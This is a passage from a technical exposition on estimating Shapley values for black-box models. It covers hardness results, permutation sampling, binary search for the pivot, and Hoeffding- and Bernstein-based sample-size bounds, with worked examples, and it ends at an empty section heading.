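The choice of replacement values also affects the difficulty. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that, with conditional removal based on a finite dataset, SHAP values are #P-hard to compute even for models that only return one of their features. This is surprising, since one pass through the data is enough to compute any model's average output. The hardness result also rules out a polynomial-time repair of the original TreeSHAP algorithm, which they show does not compute these values correctly. With marginal removal,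 the game is an average of fixed-baseline games, so a decision tree needs only one sum over its leaves for each background case. This is a practical reason to prefer marginal removal when computing exact values for a tree, regardless of the philosophical dispute.

### Why the queries have to be random

So for a black box, we can only approximate the values. This requires randomness, because no fixed list of queries of feasible length gives a good approximation for every f.

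Suppose a deterministic algorithm is computing φ_i and every query returns 0. These answers are consistent with a constant function, for which φ_i = 0. They are also consistent with the function g that is 1 on every unqueried coalition that contains i and 0 on all others. Under g, feature i contributes 1 whenever adding it forms an unqueried coalition, so its Shapley value is 1 minus the total weight of the comparisons that the algorithm has checked.

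The algorithm's best strategy is to query the smallest and largest coalitions, where each comparison has the most weight. With 50 features, it can check every case in which feature i has at most three predecessors or at most three successors, using 39,300 queries. These cases cover 8 of the 50 positions in an ordering, so φ_i is still 0.84 under g. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.42 for one of the two functions. Even with 80 billion queries, enough to cover 24 positions, the two functions' values of φ_i can differ by 0.52.

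Random queries avoid the problem because f is fixed before they are drawn. If φ_i is 0.84 under a fixed g, feature i contributes 1 in a random ordering with probability 0.84, and checking one ordering takes two queries. The probability that feature i contributes 1 in none of ten random orderings is about one in 90 million.

Bachrach and colleagues prove a related limit for the Banzhaf value. By their Theorem 3, there is a constant c such that any deterministic algorithm with an error below $c/\sqrt n$ needs on the order of $2^n/\sqrt n$ queries. The construction has n + 1 features, with n even, and concerns the last one. A coalition loses if it has fewer than n/2 of the first n features and wins if it has more. With exactly n/2, it loses without the last feature. In one version it also loses with the last feature, whose Banzhaf value is then 0. In the other versions, adding the last feature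 produces a win for exactly half of these middle coalitions, and its Banzhaf value is

$$\frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2}\approx\frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

(In the printed proof, a larger coalition wins only if it contains a smaller winning one, which gives the last feature more influence than the proof's count. Having all the larger coalitions win makes the count correct.) For n = 20, there are 184,756 middle coalitions. As long as every query to them returns 0, an algorithm has to query more than half of them before it can distinguish a value of 0 from one of 0.088.

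Bachrach and colleagues chose the Banzhaf value because it is easier to analyze. In the same functions, the last feature has exactly n/2 predecessors with probability 1/(n + 1), so its Shapley value is 0 or 1/(2(n + 1)). The argument also works for the Shapley value, but with a smaller gap, which is 1/42 for n = 20.

### How accurate can random queries be?

Bachrach and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/q(n) for the Banzhaf value with a fixed failure probability below 1/2. Here q(n) grows faster than any polynomial but stays below $2^n$.

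The construction again uses the middle coalitions. With probability 1/2, the last feature never matters. Otherwise, $2^n/q(n)$ of the middle coalitions, chosen at random, win when it joins, and its Banzhaf value is exactly 1/q(n). An algorithm whose error is below half that amount has to tell the two cases apart, which means finding at least one of the chosen coalitions. Each query succeeds with probability at most

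$$\frac{2^n}{q(n)\binom{n}{n/2}}\approx\frac{1.25\sqrt n}{q(n)}.$$

An algorithm that makes polynomially many queries is therefore almost certain to find nothing and does little better than a coin toss. In particular, achieving an error of $2^{-\sqrt n}$ takes exponentially many queries. Both theorems bound the number of queries, not computing time, so they would hold even if P = NP. They do not apply to an algorithm that can read a compact formula for f.

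This theorem, too, carries over to the Shapley value. If random middle coalitions give the last feature a Shapley value of η, each query finds one of them with probability at most (n + 1)η. Telling η from 0 therefore takes on the order of 1/(nη) queries, which is more than polynomial whenever 1/η is. Reaching an error of ε generally takes more, on the order of 1/ε² queries. But even the lower bound shows that each extra decimal place multiplies the number of queries, so sampling suits people who need two or three digits rather than ten.

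### Absolute and relative error

An additive guarantee with ε = 0.01 places the estimate within 0.01 of φ_i, whether φ_i is 0.5 or 0.0005. A relative guarantee would place it within, say, 10% of φ_i, however small φ_i is, but for a general f, achieving this takes as much computation as enumeration.

Musco and Witter show this with a function that is either 0 everywhere or 1 on a single hidden coalition. The Shapley values are all 0 in the first case and nonzero in the second. Under a relative guarantee, the estimates must be 0 in the first case and cannot be 0 in the second, so the estimator has to find out whether the hidden coalition exists.

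Suppose it has size n/2. Its members then have the value

$$\frac{2}{n\binom{n}{n/2}},$$

and the other features have the same value with a minus sign. For 20 features this is about 0.0000005. If the hidden coalition is equally likely to be any of the 184,756 of that size, and exists with probability 1/2, an algorithm needs about 166,000 queries to be right 95% of the time. An additive guarantee with ε = 0.01 accepts an estimate of 0 in both cases, and nobody deciding on a loan would miss the difference.

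Access to the formula doesn't make relative accuracy tractable in general. If f is given as a circuit, deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Arenas and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for SHAP values with independent, uniformly distributed features. Under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate these values to any desired relative accuracy, even for monotone formulas that are an OR of ANDs with at most two features each. For such formulas with ANDs of any size, Arenas and colleagues also rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that reliably decides which of two features has the higher SHAP value.

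Relative accuracy becomes possible when non-zero values can't be tiny. In *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019) treat the facts in a database as features and let f be 1 if a fixed query has an answer, such as "is there a paper by an author from this university?" Each answer needs at most k facts, where k depends on the query and not on the size of the database. If a fact ever matters, it does so when it joins some set of at most k − 1 others. The probability that exactly this set precedes it in a random ordering is at least

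$$L=\frac{1}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)},$$

so every non-zero Shapley value is at least L. An additive error of εL/(1 + ε) then keeps the estimate of every non-zero value between φ_i/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)φ_i. Zeros need separate treatment, because the relative guarantee allows no error there. These functions are monotone, so a fact with value 0 never contributes in any ordering, and its estimate is exactly 0. Without monotonicity, positive and negative contributions could cancel, and one would have to round small estimates to 0.

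The number of samples is polynomial in n for a fixed k, but it can still be large. With 100 facts and k = 2, L is 1/9,900, so a relative error of 10% requires an additive error of about 0.000009.

This does not contradict the result of Arenas and colleagues, although both cover ORs of pairs. Livshits and colleagues start from a fixed baseline in which all the facts are absent, while the SHAP game averages over random replacements, which can make a non-zero value far smaller. Non-zero Banzhaf values can also be very small. An example from Livshits and colleagues amounts to an OR of n + 1 features, where a feature matters only if all the others are off. Each feature has a Banzhaf value of $1/2^n$ but a Shapley value of $1/(n + 1)$.

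Additive error is the practical choice for a general black box, but an estimate with additive error gives little information about small values. The Shapley values of a non-constant monotone function are non-negative and sum to 1, so at most 1/ε features can have a value of ε or more. With ε = 0.05, at most 20 features can, however many the model has. In the election with a judge and 999 other voters, an estimate with error 0.01 is enough to identify the judge, whose value is 0.1, but not to distinguish an ordinary voter's value of 0.0009 from zero.

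## How does permutation sampling work?

Permutation sampling averages each feature's marginal contributions over m randomly drawn orderings, or permutations, of the features instead of all n! orderings. Each ordering gives one marginal contribution for every feature, so the same m orderings give estimates of all n Shapley values.

### The algorithm

1. Query the all-off and all-on inputs and store the two outputs. Set a running total to 0 for each feature.
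2. Draw an ordering of the n features at random, with all n! orderings equally likely.
3. Start with all features off. Switch them on one at a time in the drawn order, querying f after each switch.
4. After each switch, subtract the previous output from the new one. Add the difference, which is −1, 0 or 1, to the total of the feature just switched on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for m orderings, then divide each total by m.

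An easy way to carry out step 2 is to give each feature a random number between 0 and 1 and sort the features by their numbers.

If f is monotone and not constant, each walk adds 1 to the pivot's total and 0 to the others, so each total counts how many times that feature was the pivot. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, Matsui and Matsui describe the method in this form and point out that the counts have a multinomial distribution. The counts are distributed like the tallies from m rolls of an n-sided die that lands on side i with probability φ_i.

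### Four walks by hand

Suppose four draws for the lender's rule, $x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)$, produce the orderings below. The last ordering repeats the first, which is allowed because the draws are independent.

| Ordering | Coalitions visited | Outputs | Pivot | Estimates so far (features 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | ∅, {3}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
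| 1, 2, 3 | ∅, {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | ∅, {2}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | ∅, {3}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 |

The true values are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the home and the guarantor. The estimate for income happens to be exactly right after three walks, but the fourth moves it away from 2/3. The estimate for the guarantor ends at 0. This is not unusual, since all four walks miss the guarantor with probability $(5/6)^4$, or about 48%.

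The first three walks visit all eight coalitions, which is enough to calculate the exact values. The estimates still differ from those values because the algorithm weights each comparison by how often it came up rather than by its known probability. This hardly matters with 20 features, because 1,000 walks visit at most 19,002 of the 1,048,576 coalitions, too few to calculate the exact values.

### Why the estimates are right on average

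Write $X_i(\pi)$ for feature i's marginal contribution in the ordering π, and $\hat\varphi_i$ for the average of these contributions over the sampled orderings $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$. Since each ordering has probability 1/n!,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_i(\pi_k)]=\sum_{\pi}\frac{1}{n!}\Big[f(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-f(P_i(\pi))\Big]=\varphi_i,$$

which is the definition of the Shapley value. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so

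$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_i]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}[X_i(\pi_k)]=\varphi_i.$$

An estimator with this property is unbiased. The proof requires each ordering to be uniformly distributed, but the orderings don't have to be independent, so a sampling scheme can use related ones, such as an ordering and its reverse. Independence matters only when we work out how far the estimates are likely to be from the true values.

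The proof also assumes that m does not depend on the results. Suppose someone keeps drawing orderings until the guarantor has been the pivot once, and then stops. If that takes N walks, the guarantor's estimate is 1/N, and its expected value is

$$\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{N-1}=\frac{\ln 6}{5}\approx 0.36,$$

more than twice the true value of 1/6.

The sum of the estimates is exact in every run, because the contributions in each walk add up to f(all on) − f(all off), and so do their averages over m walks. The errors therefore sum to zero. In the example they are +1/12, +1/12 and −1/6. Checking the total can reveal a bug in the code, but not whether the individual estimates are accurate, because the total is already correct after one walk, when income has all the credit.

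### How many queries does a walk take?

A marginal contribution is the difference between two outputs, so computing all n of them separately takes 2n queries per ordering. Taken literally, the pseudocode in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) does this, since it evaluates the coalition both with and without each new player. But the coalition after adding one player is also the coalition before adding the next, so reusing the last output reduces the total to n + 1 queries. Every ordering starts with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so storing those two outputs leaves n − 1 new queries per ordering.

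For 20 features and 1,000 orderings, the three versions take 40,000, 21,000 and 19,002 queries. Storing every output saves a little more. There are only 20 coalitions of size 1 and 20 of size 19, so the second and second-to-last inputs of the 1,000 walks need at most 40 queries in total instead of 2,000.

If each walk takes its replacement values from a new background case, the all-off input changes from walk to walk. The all-on input is still the case being explained, so its output can be reused, and each walk needs n queries.

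### Estimating one feature

Sometimes only one feature is of interest, for example a postcode that an auditor suspects of standing in for race. Most of a walk is then wasted. It is enough to draw an ordering and query two coalitions, the feature's predecessors with and without the feature itself. The order among the predecessors is irrelevant, so there is no need to draw a full ordering either:

1. Draw a number p uniformly from [0, 1].
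2. Switch each of the other n − 1 features on with probability p, independently.
3. Query this coalition with and without feature i, and record the difference.
4. Repeat m times and average the differences.

This is equivalent to drawing an ordering. Suppose the n features arrive at independent, uniformly random times in [0, 1]. Ties have probability 0, and by symmetry every order of arrival is equally likely, so sorting the features by arrival time gives a uniformly random ordering. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p, independently of the rest, so the set of predecessors has the same distribution as the coalition in step 2. The arrival time of feature i is uniform, as step 1 requires.

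The coalition formula gives the same result. For a coalition S of s other features, the probability of drawing exactly S is

$$\int_0^1 p^s(1-p)^{n-1-s}\,dp=\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight of S in the Shapley value.

Each sample has to use the same p for all the other features. If each feature gets its own random p, it is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the average converges to the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value. For income in the lender's rule, that gives 3/4 instead of 2/3. This bug is easy to miss because the output doesn't look wrong.

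Estimating a feature separately takes two queries per sample, whatever the total number of features. With 20 features, a walk takes 19 new queries, so for the same number of samples per feature, walks take fewer queries than separate estimates only when you need estimates for ten or more features.

### Owen's integral

Averaging over p is what Owen's formula for the Shapley value does. Let $F(q_1,\dots,q_n)$ be the expected output of f when each feature j is on with probability $q_j$, independently. Owen called this function the multilinear extension of the game. Its partial derivative with respect to $q_i$ is the expected marginal contribution of feature i, and the Shapley value is the integral of this derivative along the line where all the probabilities are equal:

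$$\varphi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial q_i}(p,\dots,p)\,dp.$$

For the lender's rule, $F=q_1(q_2+q_3-q_2q_3)$. Income's expected contribution is $2p-p^2$, which integrates to 2/3, and the home's is $p(1-p)$, which integrates to 1/6. Income matters more when more features are on. The home matters most at $p = 1/2$ and not at all at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

The values add up here for much the same reason as in a walk. By the chain rule, the n partial derivatives sum to the rate at which F(p, …, p) changes with p, so integrating this rate from p = 0 to p = 1 gives F(1, …, 1) − F(0, …, 0), which is f(all on) − f(all off). Kalai and Lifshitz give this argument for monotone functions, where the formula for this rate is known as Russo's lemma.

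Grofman, Lindner and Owen, in *Modified Power Indices for Indirect Voting*, explain the integral with a parable. The players agree to meet at a fixed time but arrive in random order because of wrong watches and unforeseen delays, and each is paid their marginal contribution on arrival. The expected payments equal the Shapley values only if all the arrival times have the same distribution. In their example, any two of three voters can win, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. When the voters' arrival times are normally distributed with means of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected payments become 0.323, 0.490 and 0.187, because the voter who tends to arrive in the middle is most often the pivot.

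### Finding the pivot by binary search

If f is monotone, the outputs along a walk are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so binary search can find the pivot, the feature that changes the output, without querying the whole walk. The all-off output is 0 and the all-on output is 1 (if they are equal, f is constant and every Shapley value is 0). We first query the coalition halfway along the walk. If the output is 1, the pivot is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. We repeat this on the half containing the pivot until only one feature is left.

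Each query halves the number of candidates, so the search takes $\log_2 n$ queries, rounded up. That is 5 queries instead of 19 for 20 features, and 10 instead of 999 for the election with a judge and 999 other voters. The estimates are identical to those from complete walks through the same orderings. No method can guarantee finding the pivot of a given walk with fewer queries, since k yes/no answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ positions.

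Binary search for the pivot saves much time only when queries are slow. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, bound the time to find the pivot by a multiple of n. In a weighted vote, one can find it by adding up the weights until they reach the quota. Drawing the ordering already takes about n steps, so a faster search would hardly shorten the total. But when the oracle is a large model, queries take up nearly all the time. A complete walk can send all its queries to the model in one batch, while binary search must wait for each answer before choosing the next query. Searching many orderings in parallel solves this, because their queries at each step can be batched together.

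For functions that are not monotone, binary search gives wrong answers. Take the lender who requires an income and either a home or no debt, $x_1 \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ OR NOT } x_3)$. In the ordering 1, 3, 2 the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1. A search that starts by querying {1} sees a 1, concludes that income is the pivot and stops. It misses the other two changes. This is what happens over all six orderings:

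| Method | Income | Home | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete walks (correct) | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Binary search, first query after one feature | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Binary search, first query after two features | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The two searches differ only in how they round the midpoint of a walk with three steps. Both give totals of 1, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. The outputs within a search don't reveal it either. Every 0 moves the search to larger coalitions and every 1 moves it to smaller ones, so the tested coalitions that give 0 are always smaller than those that give 1, as they would be for a monotone function.

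It can also miss every feature's contribution. If a lender approves only applicants who have an income and no debt, the output is 0 both with all features off and with all features on, so no feature appears to matter. But the Shapley values are 1/2 for income and −1/2 for debt.

Recovering all the contributions in a general walk takes at least n − 1 new queries, one for each coalition between the end points. None of these coalitions can be skipped, because changing the output of any one of them changes the contributions of the features added just before and just after it.

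A monotone model can still give an f that is not monotone, depending on the replacement values, so running a few complete walks is a useful check that takes little computation. A single drop from 1 to 0 proves that f is not monotone, but finding no drops doesn't prove that f is monotone.

### From the Electoral College to Python packages

The method dates from *Values of Large Games, IV*, a 1960 RAND memorandum in which Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley estimated the power of the states in the US Electoral College. Each state is a player with as many votes as it has electors, and there are far too many orderings of the states to list.

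Mann and Shapley tried several sampling methods, and Matsui and Matsui describe one that worked well, the "cycling scheme". It singles out one player, puts the others in random order, rotates this order through all n − 1 starting points, and inserts the chosen player at each of the n positions in every rotation. One shuffle yields n(n − 1) orderings, or 20 for five players. These orderings are far from independent, but the average is still unbiased because a random rotation with the player inserted at a random position is a uniformly random ordering.

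Two years later, in *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) calculated the exact values for a 51-player version. Like the earlier study, they found that the Electoral College systematically favours larger states. The bias is modest when a state's power is compared with its share of the votes. In the exact values that Matsui and Matsui report for the 1990s, the largest state has 10.0% of the electoral votes and 10.8% of the power, while a state with three electors has 0.56% of the votes and 0.54% of the power.

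Matsui and Matsui also show how to use the weights to improve the estimates. A player with more votes can't have less power than a player with fewer, so estimates in the wrong order must contain sampling error. If a player with 11 votes is the pivot 30 times and one with 10 votes is the pivot 34 times, the correction averages the two counts and assigns 32 to both. A black-box model usually comes with no such ranking of its features.

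As an alternative to sampling, Owen (1975), in *Evaluation of a Presidential Election Game*, used his integral to approximate the power of voters, and checked the likely error on the Electoral College. For a weighted vote, the number of votes that have arrived by time t is roughly normally distributed, so the integral can be computed numerically. Grofman and colleagues recall that, on 1970 census figures, Owen found a voter in California to have 2.86 times as much power as one in North Dakota, although North Dakota had 2.87 times as many electoral votes per head. But the normal approximation requires the weights, which are hidden in a black box.

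Mann and Shapley did not fully analyze the error. Bachrach and colleagues, who derive their confidence intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, note that it was not published until 1963. In 2009, the same year as their paper, Castro and colleagues described sampling for any game whose coalition values take polynomial time to compute, and showed how to estimate the number of orderings needed. Many authors now cite them for the method, which is sometimes called ApproShapley. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) still uses the simplest version, which it credits to Mann and Shapley, to divide the savings from building a shared network.

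Several Python packages implement permutation sampling, including shapiq. It stores the values of the empty and full coalitions, so each ordering takes only n − 1 further evaluations, and it evaluates coalitions in batches. shapiq's *PermutationSamplingSV* example has eight players and a budget of 200 evaluations, of which it uses 198: two for the empty and full coalitions and seven for each of 28 orderings.

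The estimates in that example are exact apart from rounding, partly by luck. Six of the players add a fixed amount to every coalition, so even one ordering gives their values exactly. The other two also add a bonus of 0.5 when both are present, and each ordering credits it to the later of the two. Their estimates are exact only if each is the later one in 14 of the 28 orderings, which happens with a probability of about 15%.

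The shapley package, which counts pivots in weighted voting games, draws 1,000 orderings by default. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling*, which is for models built with PyTorch, draws 25 by default. With a yes/no decision and a fixed baseline, 25 orderings can only produce estimates that are multiples of 0.04.

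## How many queries bring every value within ε?

After four walks through the lender's rule, the guarantor's estimate was 0, while its true value was 1/6. More walks give better estimates. We want all n estimates to be within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. Using Hoeffding's inequality, we can calculate in advance how many walks are enough, given only the range of f's marginal contributions.

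### Hoeffding's inequality for one value

Let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be independent random variables with the same mean μ, all confined to an interval of length r, and let $\bar X$ be their average. Then

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

To prove this, let $Y_k=X_k-\mu$ and λ > 0. Hoeffding showed that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Y_k}]\le e^{\lambda^2r^2/8}$ when $X_k$ lies in an interval of length r. Because the variables are independent, the expectation of $e^{\lambda(Y_1+\dots+Y_m)}$ is at most $e^{m\lambda^2r^2/8}$. If the average exceeds μ by ε or more, this exponential is at least $e^{\lambda m\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable with mean a reaches b with probability at most a/b), that happens with probability at most $e^{m\lambda^2r^2/8-\lambda m\varepsilon}$. Setting λ = 4ε/r² minimizes this bound, giving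 $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2}$. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, which gives the factor of 2.

In our case $X_k$ is feature i's marginal contribution in the kth walk, so μ is φ_i and the average is the estimate. Contributions lie between −1 and 1, which makes r = 2. If f is monotone they are 0 or 1, and r = 1. (A feature that only ever lowers the output also has r = 1. If every feature has a fixed direction, some up and some down, the smaller range applies to all of them, although f is not monotone and binary search for the pivot would fail.)

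Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Bachrach and colleagues derive this bound for r = 1. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues derive it for any r in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013). With ε = δ = 0.05, estimating one value takes 2,952 samples in general, or 738 if f is monotone. Each sample takes two queries.

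### From one value to all of them

With 20 features there are 20 chances to miss. The union bound deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each feature's estimate misses with probability at most δ/n, then the probability that any of them misses is at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/n gives

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\quad\text{for any } f,\qquad m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\quad\text{for monotone } f.$$

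Ushioda and colleagues prove the second bound for weighted votes, but their proof uses only the fact that each ordering has one pivot. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses the same argument to value training data, where payoffs need not be 0 or 1. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) queries a trained approximation of the true payoff, so its bound has a second term, twice the approximation's largest error. More sampling does not reduce this term. For a yes/no payoff, a single wrong answer makes the largest error 1 and the bound useless.

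All n contributions in a walk come from the same ordering, so they are far from independent. For example, if income is the pivot in a walk through a monotone function, every other feature contributed 0. The guarantee still holds because we apply Hoeffding's inequality to one feature at a time, which requires independence only between walks, and the union bound holds however the n misses are related. If the 20 estimates were fully independent, we could allow each a failure probability of 0.00256 instead of 0.0025, but this would reduce the number of orderings by only 4, from 1,337 to 1,333.

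The dependence does matter when comparing two features. In a monotone function, each walk credits at most one feature, so the errors for two features tend to have opposite signs. For values of 0.2 and 0.1, the variance of the difference is 0.29 per walk, but adding the two variances as if the features were independent gives 0.25. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which audits choice experiments simulated with language models, avoids this mistake by taking the difference within each ordering before computing a standard error.

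### Twenty features

For n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, ln(2n/δ) = ln 800 ≈ 6.685, and the bounds come to:

| Method | Orderings | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any f, complete walks | 5,348 | 112,308 |
| Monotone f, complete walks | 1,337 | 28,077 |
| Monotone f, binary search for the pivot | 1,337 | at most 6,687 |
| Enumeration of all coalitions | none | 1,048,576 |

The first two rows count n + 1 queries per walk. Storing the outputs for the empty and full coalitions reduces 112,308 to 101,614.

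The number of orderings depends mostly on ε. Halving ε quadruples it, while lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 5,348 to only 8,478. Increasing the number of features from 20 to 2,000, with δ still at 0.05, raises it to only 9,032, although each walk is then a hundred times longer.

Many applications draw far fewer orderings than this. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which divides credit among the channels at each position of a grid, states a concentration bound for permutation sampling but uses at most 10 permutations per grid cell in its experiments. With 10 orderings, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in a single value only to 43% of the range of its contributions, at 95% confidence. With Captum's default of 25 orderings, the limit is 0.54 for a general Boolean function and 0.27 for a monotone one. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but showing that requires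 evidence other than this bound.

### When enumeration is cheaper

Enumeration takes $2^n$ queries and has no sampling error. At ε = δ = 0.05, it also takes fewer queries than sampling for up to 16 features. With 16 features, enumeration takes 65,536 queries, while sampling takes 77,552 even with the two end points stored. With 17 features, enumeration takes 131,072 and sampling takes 83,490. If f is monotone and we search for pivots when sampling, enumeration takes fewer queries only up to 12 features (4,096 against 4,942). That limit is slightly higher if enumeration skips coalitions whose outputs follow from monotonicity.

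A stricter ε favours enumeration. At ε = 0.01, sampling with 20 features would need 133,693 orderings and about 2.5 million queries, more than twice the number of coalitions. At this ε, enumeration needs fewer queries than sampling for up to 21 features.

All this assumes a deterministic oracle, which always returns the same answer for the same coalition. If the model's output is random, one query per coalition no longer gives exact values. Drawing replacement values from background data also changes the comparison, because enumeration must then cover every coalition for every background case. With 100 cases, enumeration takes fewer queries than sampling only up to 8 features, while the number of walks sampling needs stays the same.

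### What knowledge of the variance buys

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which a feature's contributions fall at the two ends of their range equally often. For a monotone f, this happens when the feature is the pivot in half of all orderings, which is true of few features. A feature with value φ contributes 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is σ² = φ(1 − φ), which is 0.25 for φ = 0.5 but only 0.0475 for φ = 0.05.

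Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which depends only on the variance, to derive the requirement m ≥ σ²/(δε²). For a single feature of value 0.05, this gives 380 orderings, about half of Hoeffding's 738. But the requirement grows with 1/δ rather than ln(1/δ), so a union bound over 20 features, which replaces δ with δ/20, multiplies it by 20, from 380 to 7,600.

Bernstein's inequality combines the variance with the range. If no contribution differs from its mean by more than b, then

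$$\Pr\big(|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2+2b\varepsilon/3}\right).$$

For a monotone f we can take b = 1. With the union bound over 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, the three inequalities require approximately these numbers of orderings:

| True value φ | Hoeffding | Chebyshev | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,337 | 1,584 | 142 |
| 0.05 | 1,337 | 7,600 | 343 |
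| 0.20 | 1,337 | 25,600 | 945 |
| 0.50 | 1,337 | 40,000 | 1,426 |

For a monotone function, Bernstein's inequality requires fewer orderings than Hoeffding's unless a feature's Shapley value φ is between about 0.37 and 0.63, which can be true of at most two features. The saving can be larger for non-monotone functions. If a feature changes the output in only 10% of orderings, the variance of its marginal contribution is at most 0.1, and Bernstein's inequality requires about 713 orderings instead of the 5,348 required by Hoeffding's.

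There is something circular about this, since for a monotone f, knowing the variance amounts to knowing the value we set out to estimate. An upper bound is enough, though. If f is monotone and 20 features are known to be interchangeable, none can have a value above 1/20, and 343 orderings suffice for all of them. (We could of course just assign them equal values.)

A known ranking of the features can also reduce the number of orderings needed. In a weighted vote, if a player is the pivot in an ordering, swapping that player with the next heavier one makes the heavier player the pivot. Ushioda and colleagues use these swaps to share the credit from each ordering equally among a group of the heaviest players, and the size of the group depends on the ordering. The ith heaviest player then receives at most 1/i per ordering, so the range in Hoeffding's inequality is 1/i. The failure probabilities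 therefore fall fast enough with i that their sum stays bounded for any number of players. At ε = δ = 0.05, 763 orderings are enough for either 20 or 20,000 players.

### Simulated elections

Bachrach and colleagues tested how loose the bound is. They generated weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, few enough to compute the exact values. They drew the weights from a uniform distribution on 1 to 20, or from a normal distribution with mean 10 and a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3, and set a random quota between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. For each game they ran the estimator 10,000 times, each time with the number of samples that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one value.

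Both ε and δ were 0.025 or 0.05. In the eight games reported, the average error of the estimated Shapley values was between 0.004 and 0.009. The share of estimates that missed by more than ε was at most 0.00007, and it was 0 in two games. In one game with 10 players and ε = δ = 0.025, one estimate in 100,000 missed by more than ε, while the bound allowed one in 40.

Five games were then run with 3/16 of the prescribed number of samples, and a sixth with 1/4. Between 1.1% and 4.1% of the estimates were off by more than ε, which was still within the guaranteed failure rate in every game.

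Low variance explains nearly all of this. Twelve players have an average value of 1/12, which gives a variance of about 0.076 instead of the 0.25 that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. With 738 orderings, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.010 and an average error of about 0.008, matching what Bachrach and colleagues found for a game of 12 players at ε = δ = 0.05. An error of 0.05 is nearly five standard deviations. A function with one dominant feature would show much less slack, so these results don't justify cutting the sample to a quarter for an arbitrary model. They are also rates for individual estimates, and the chance that at least one of twelve values is off by more than ε is higher.

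### The normal approximation

Practitioners often use a shorter route. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent contributions is approximately normal, so they report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. *SHAP@k* (2023) describes this interval for sampled SHAP values, and *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* uses it with 1,000 orderings. Solving for the number of orderings gives

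$$m\ge\frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where z is 1.96 for δ = 0.05. Castro, Gómez and Tejada based the error bound in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009) on the same theorem.

Maleki and colleagues object that the central limit theorem describes what happens as m goes to infinity. For finite m, the difference between the true distribution of the average and the normal curve adds a further error, whose size is unknown unless the distribution of the contributions is known. Their Chebyshev and Hoeffding bounds hold for every m but require more orderings. For a single value of a monotone function with the worst-case variance of 0.25 and ε = δ = 0.05, the normal approximation requires 385 orderings, Hoeffding's inequality 738 and Chebyshev's 2,000.

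The normal approximation can fail for a Boolean function when a feature is rarely the pivot. Suppose a feature is the pivot in 1% of orderings and the sample contains 100 orderings. In 37% of runs the feature is never the pivot, so the estimate and its standard error are both 0, and the nominal 95% interval is the single point 0. That interval misses the true value, but the estimate is only 0.01 away from it, which is within the additive error allowed by ε = 0.05. The approximation fails mainly for values too small to matter at the chosen ε. For features that are the pivot reasonably often, the average over a thousand orderings is close to normally distributed.

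With 20 features, the union bound requires that each estimate miss with probability at most 0.0025, so the normal approximation has to be accurate further out in the tails, where it tends to be poorer. Bachrach and colleagues reject it for ranking players because the small errors in confidence add up over many intervals.

### Stopping when the estimates are good enough

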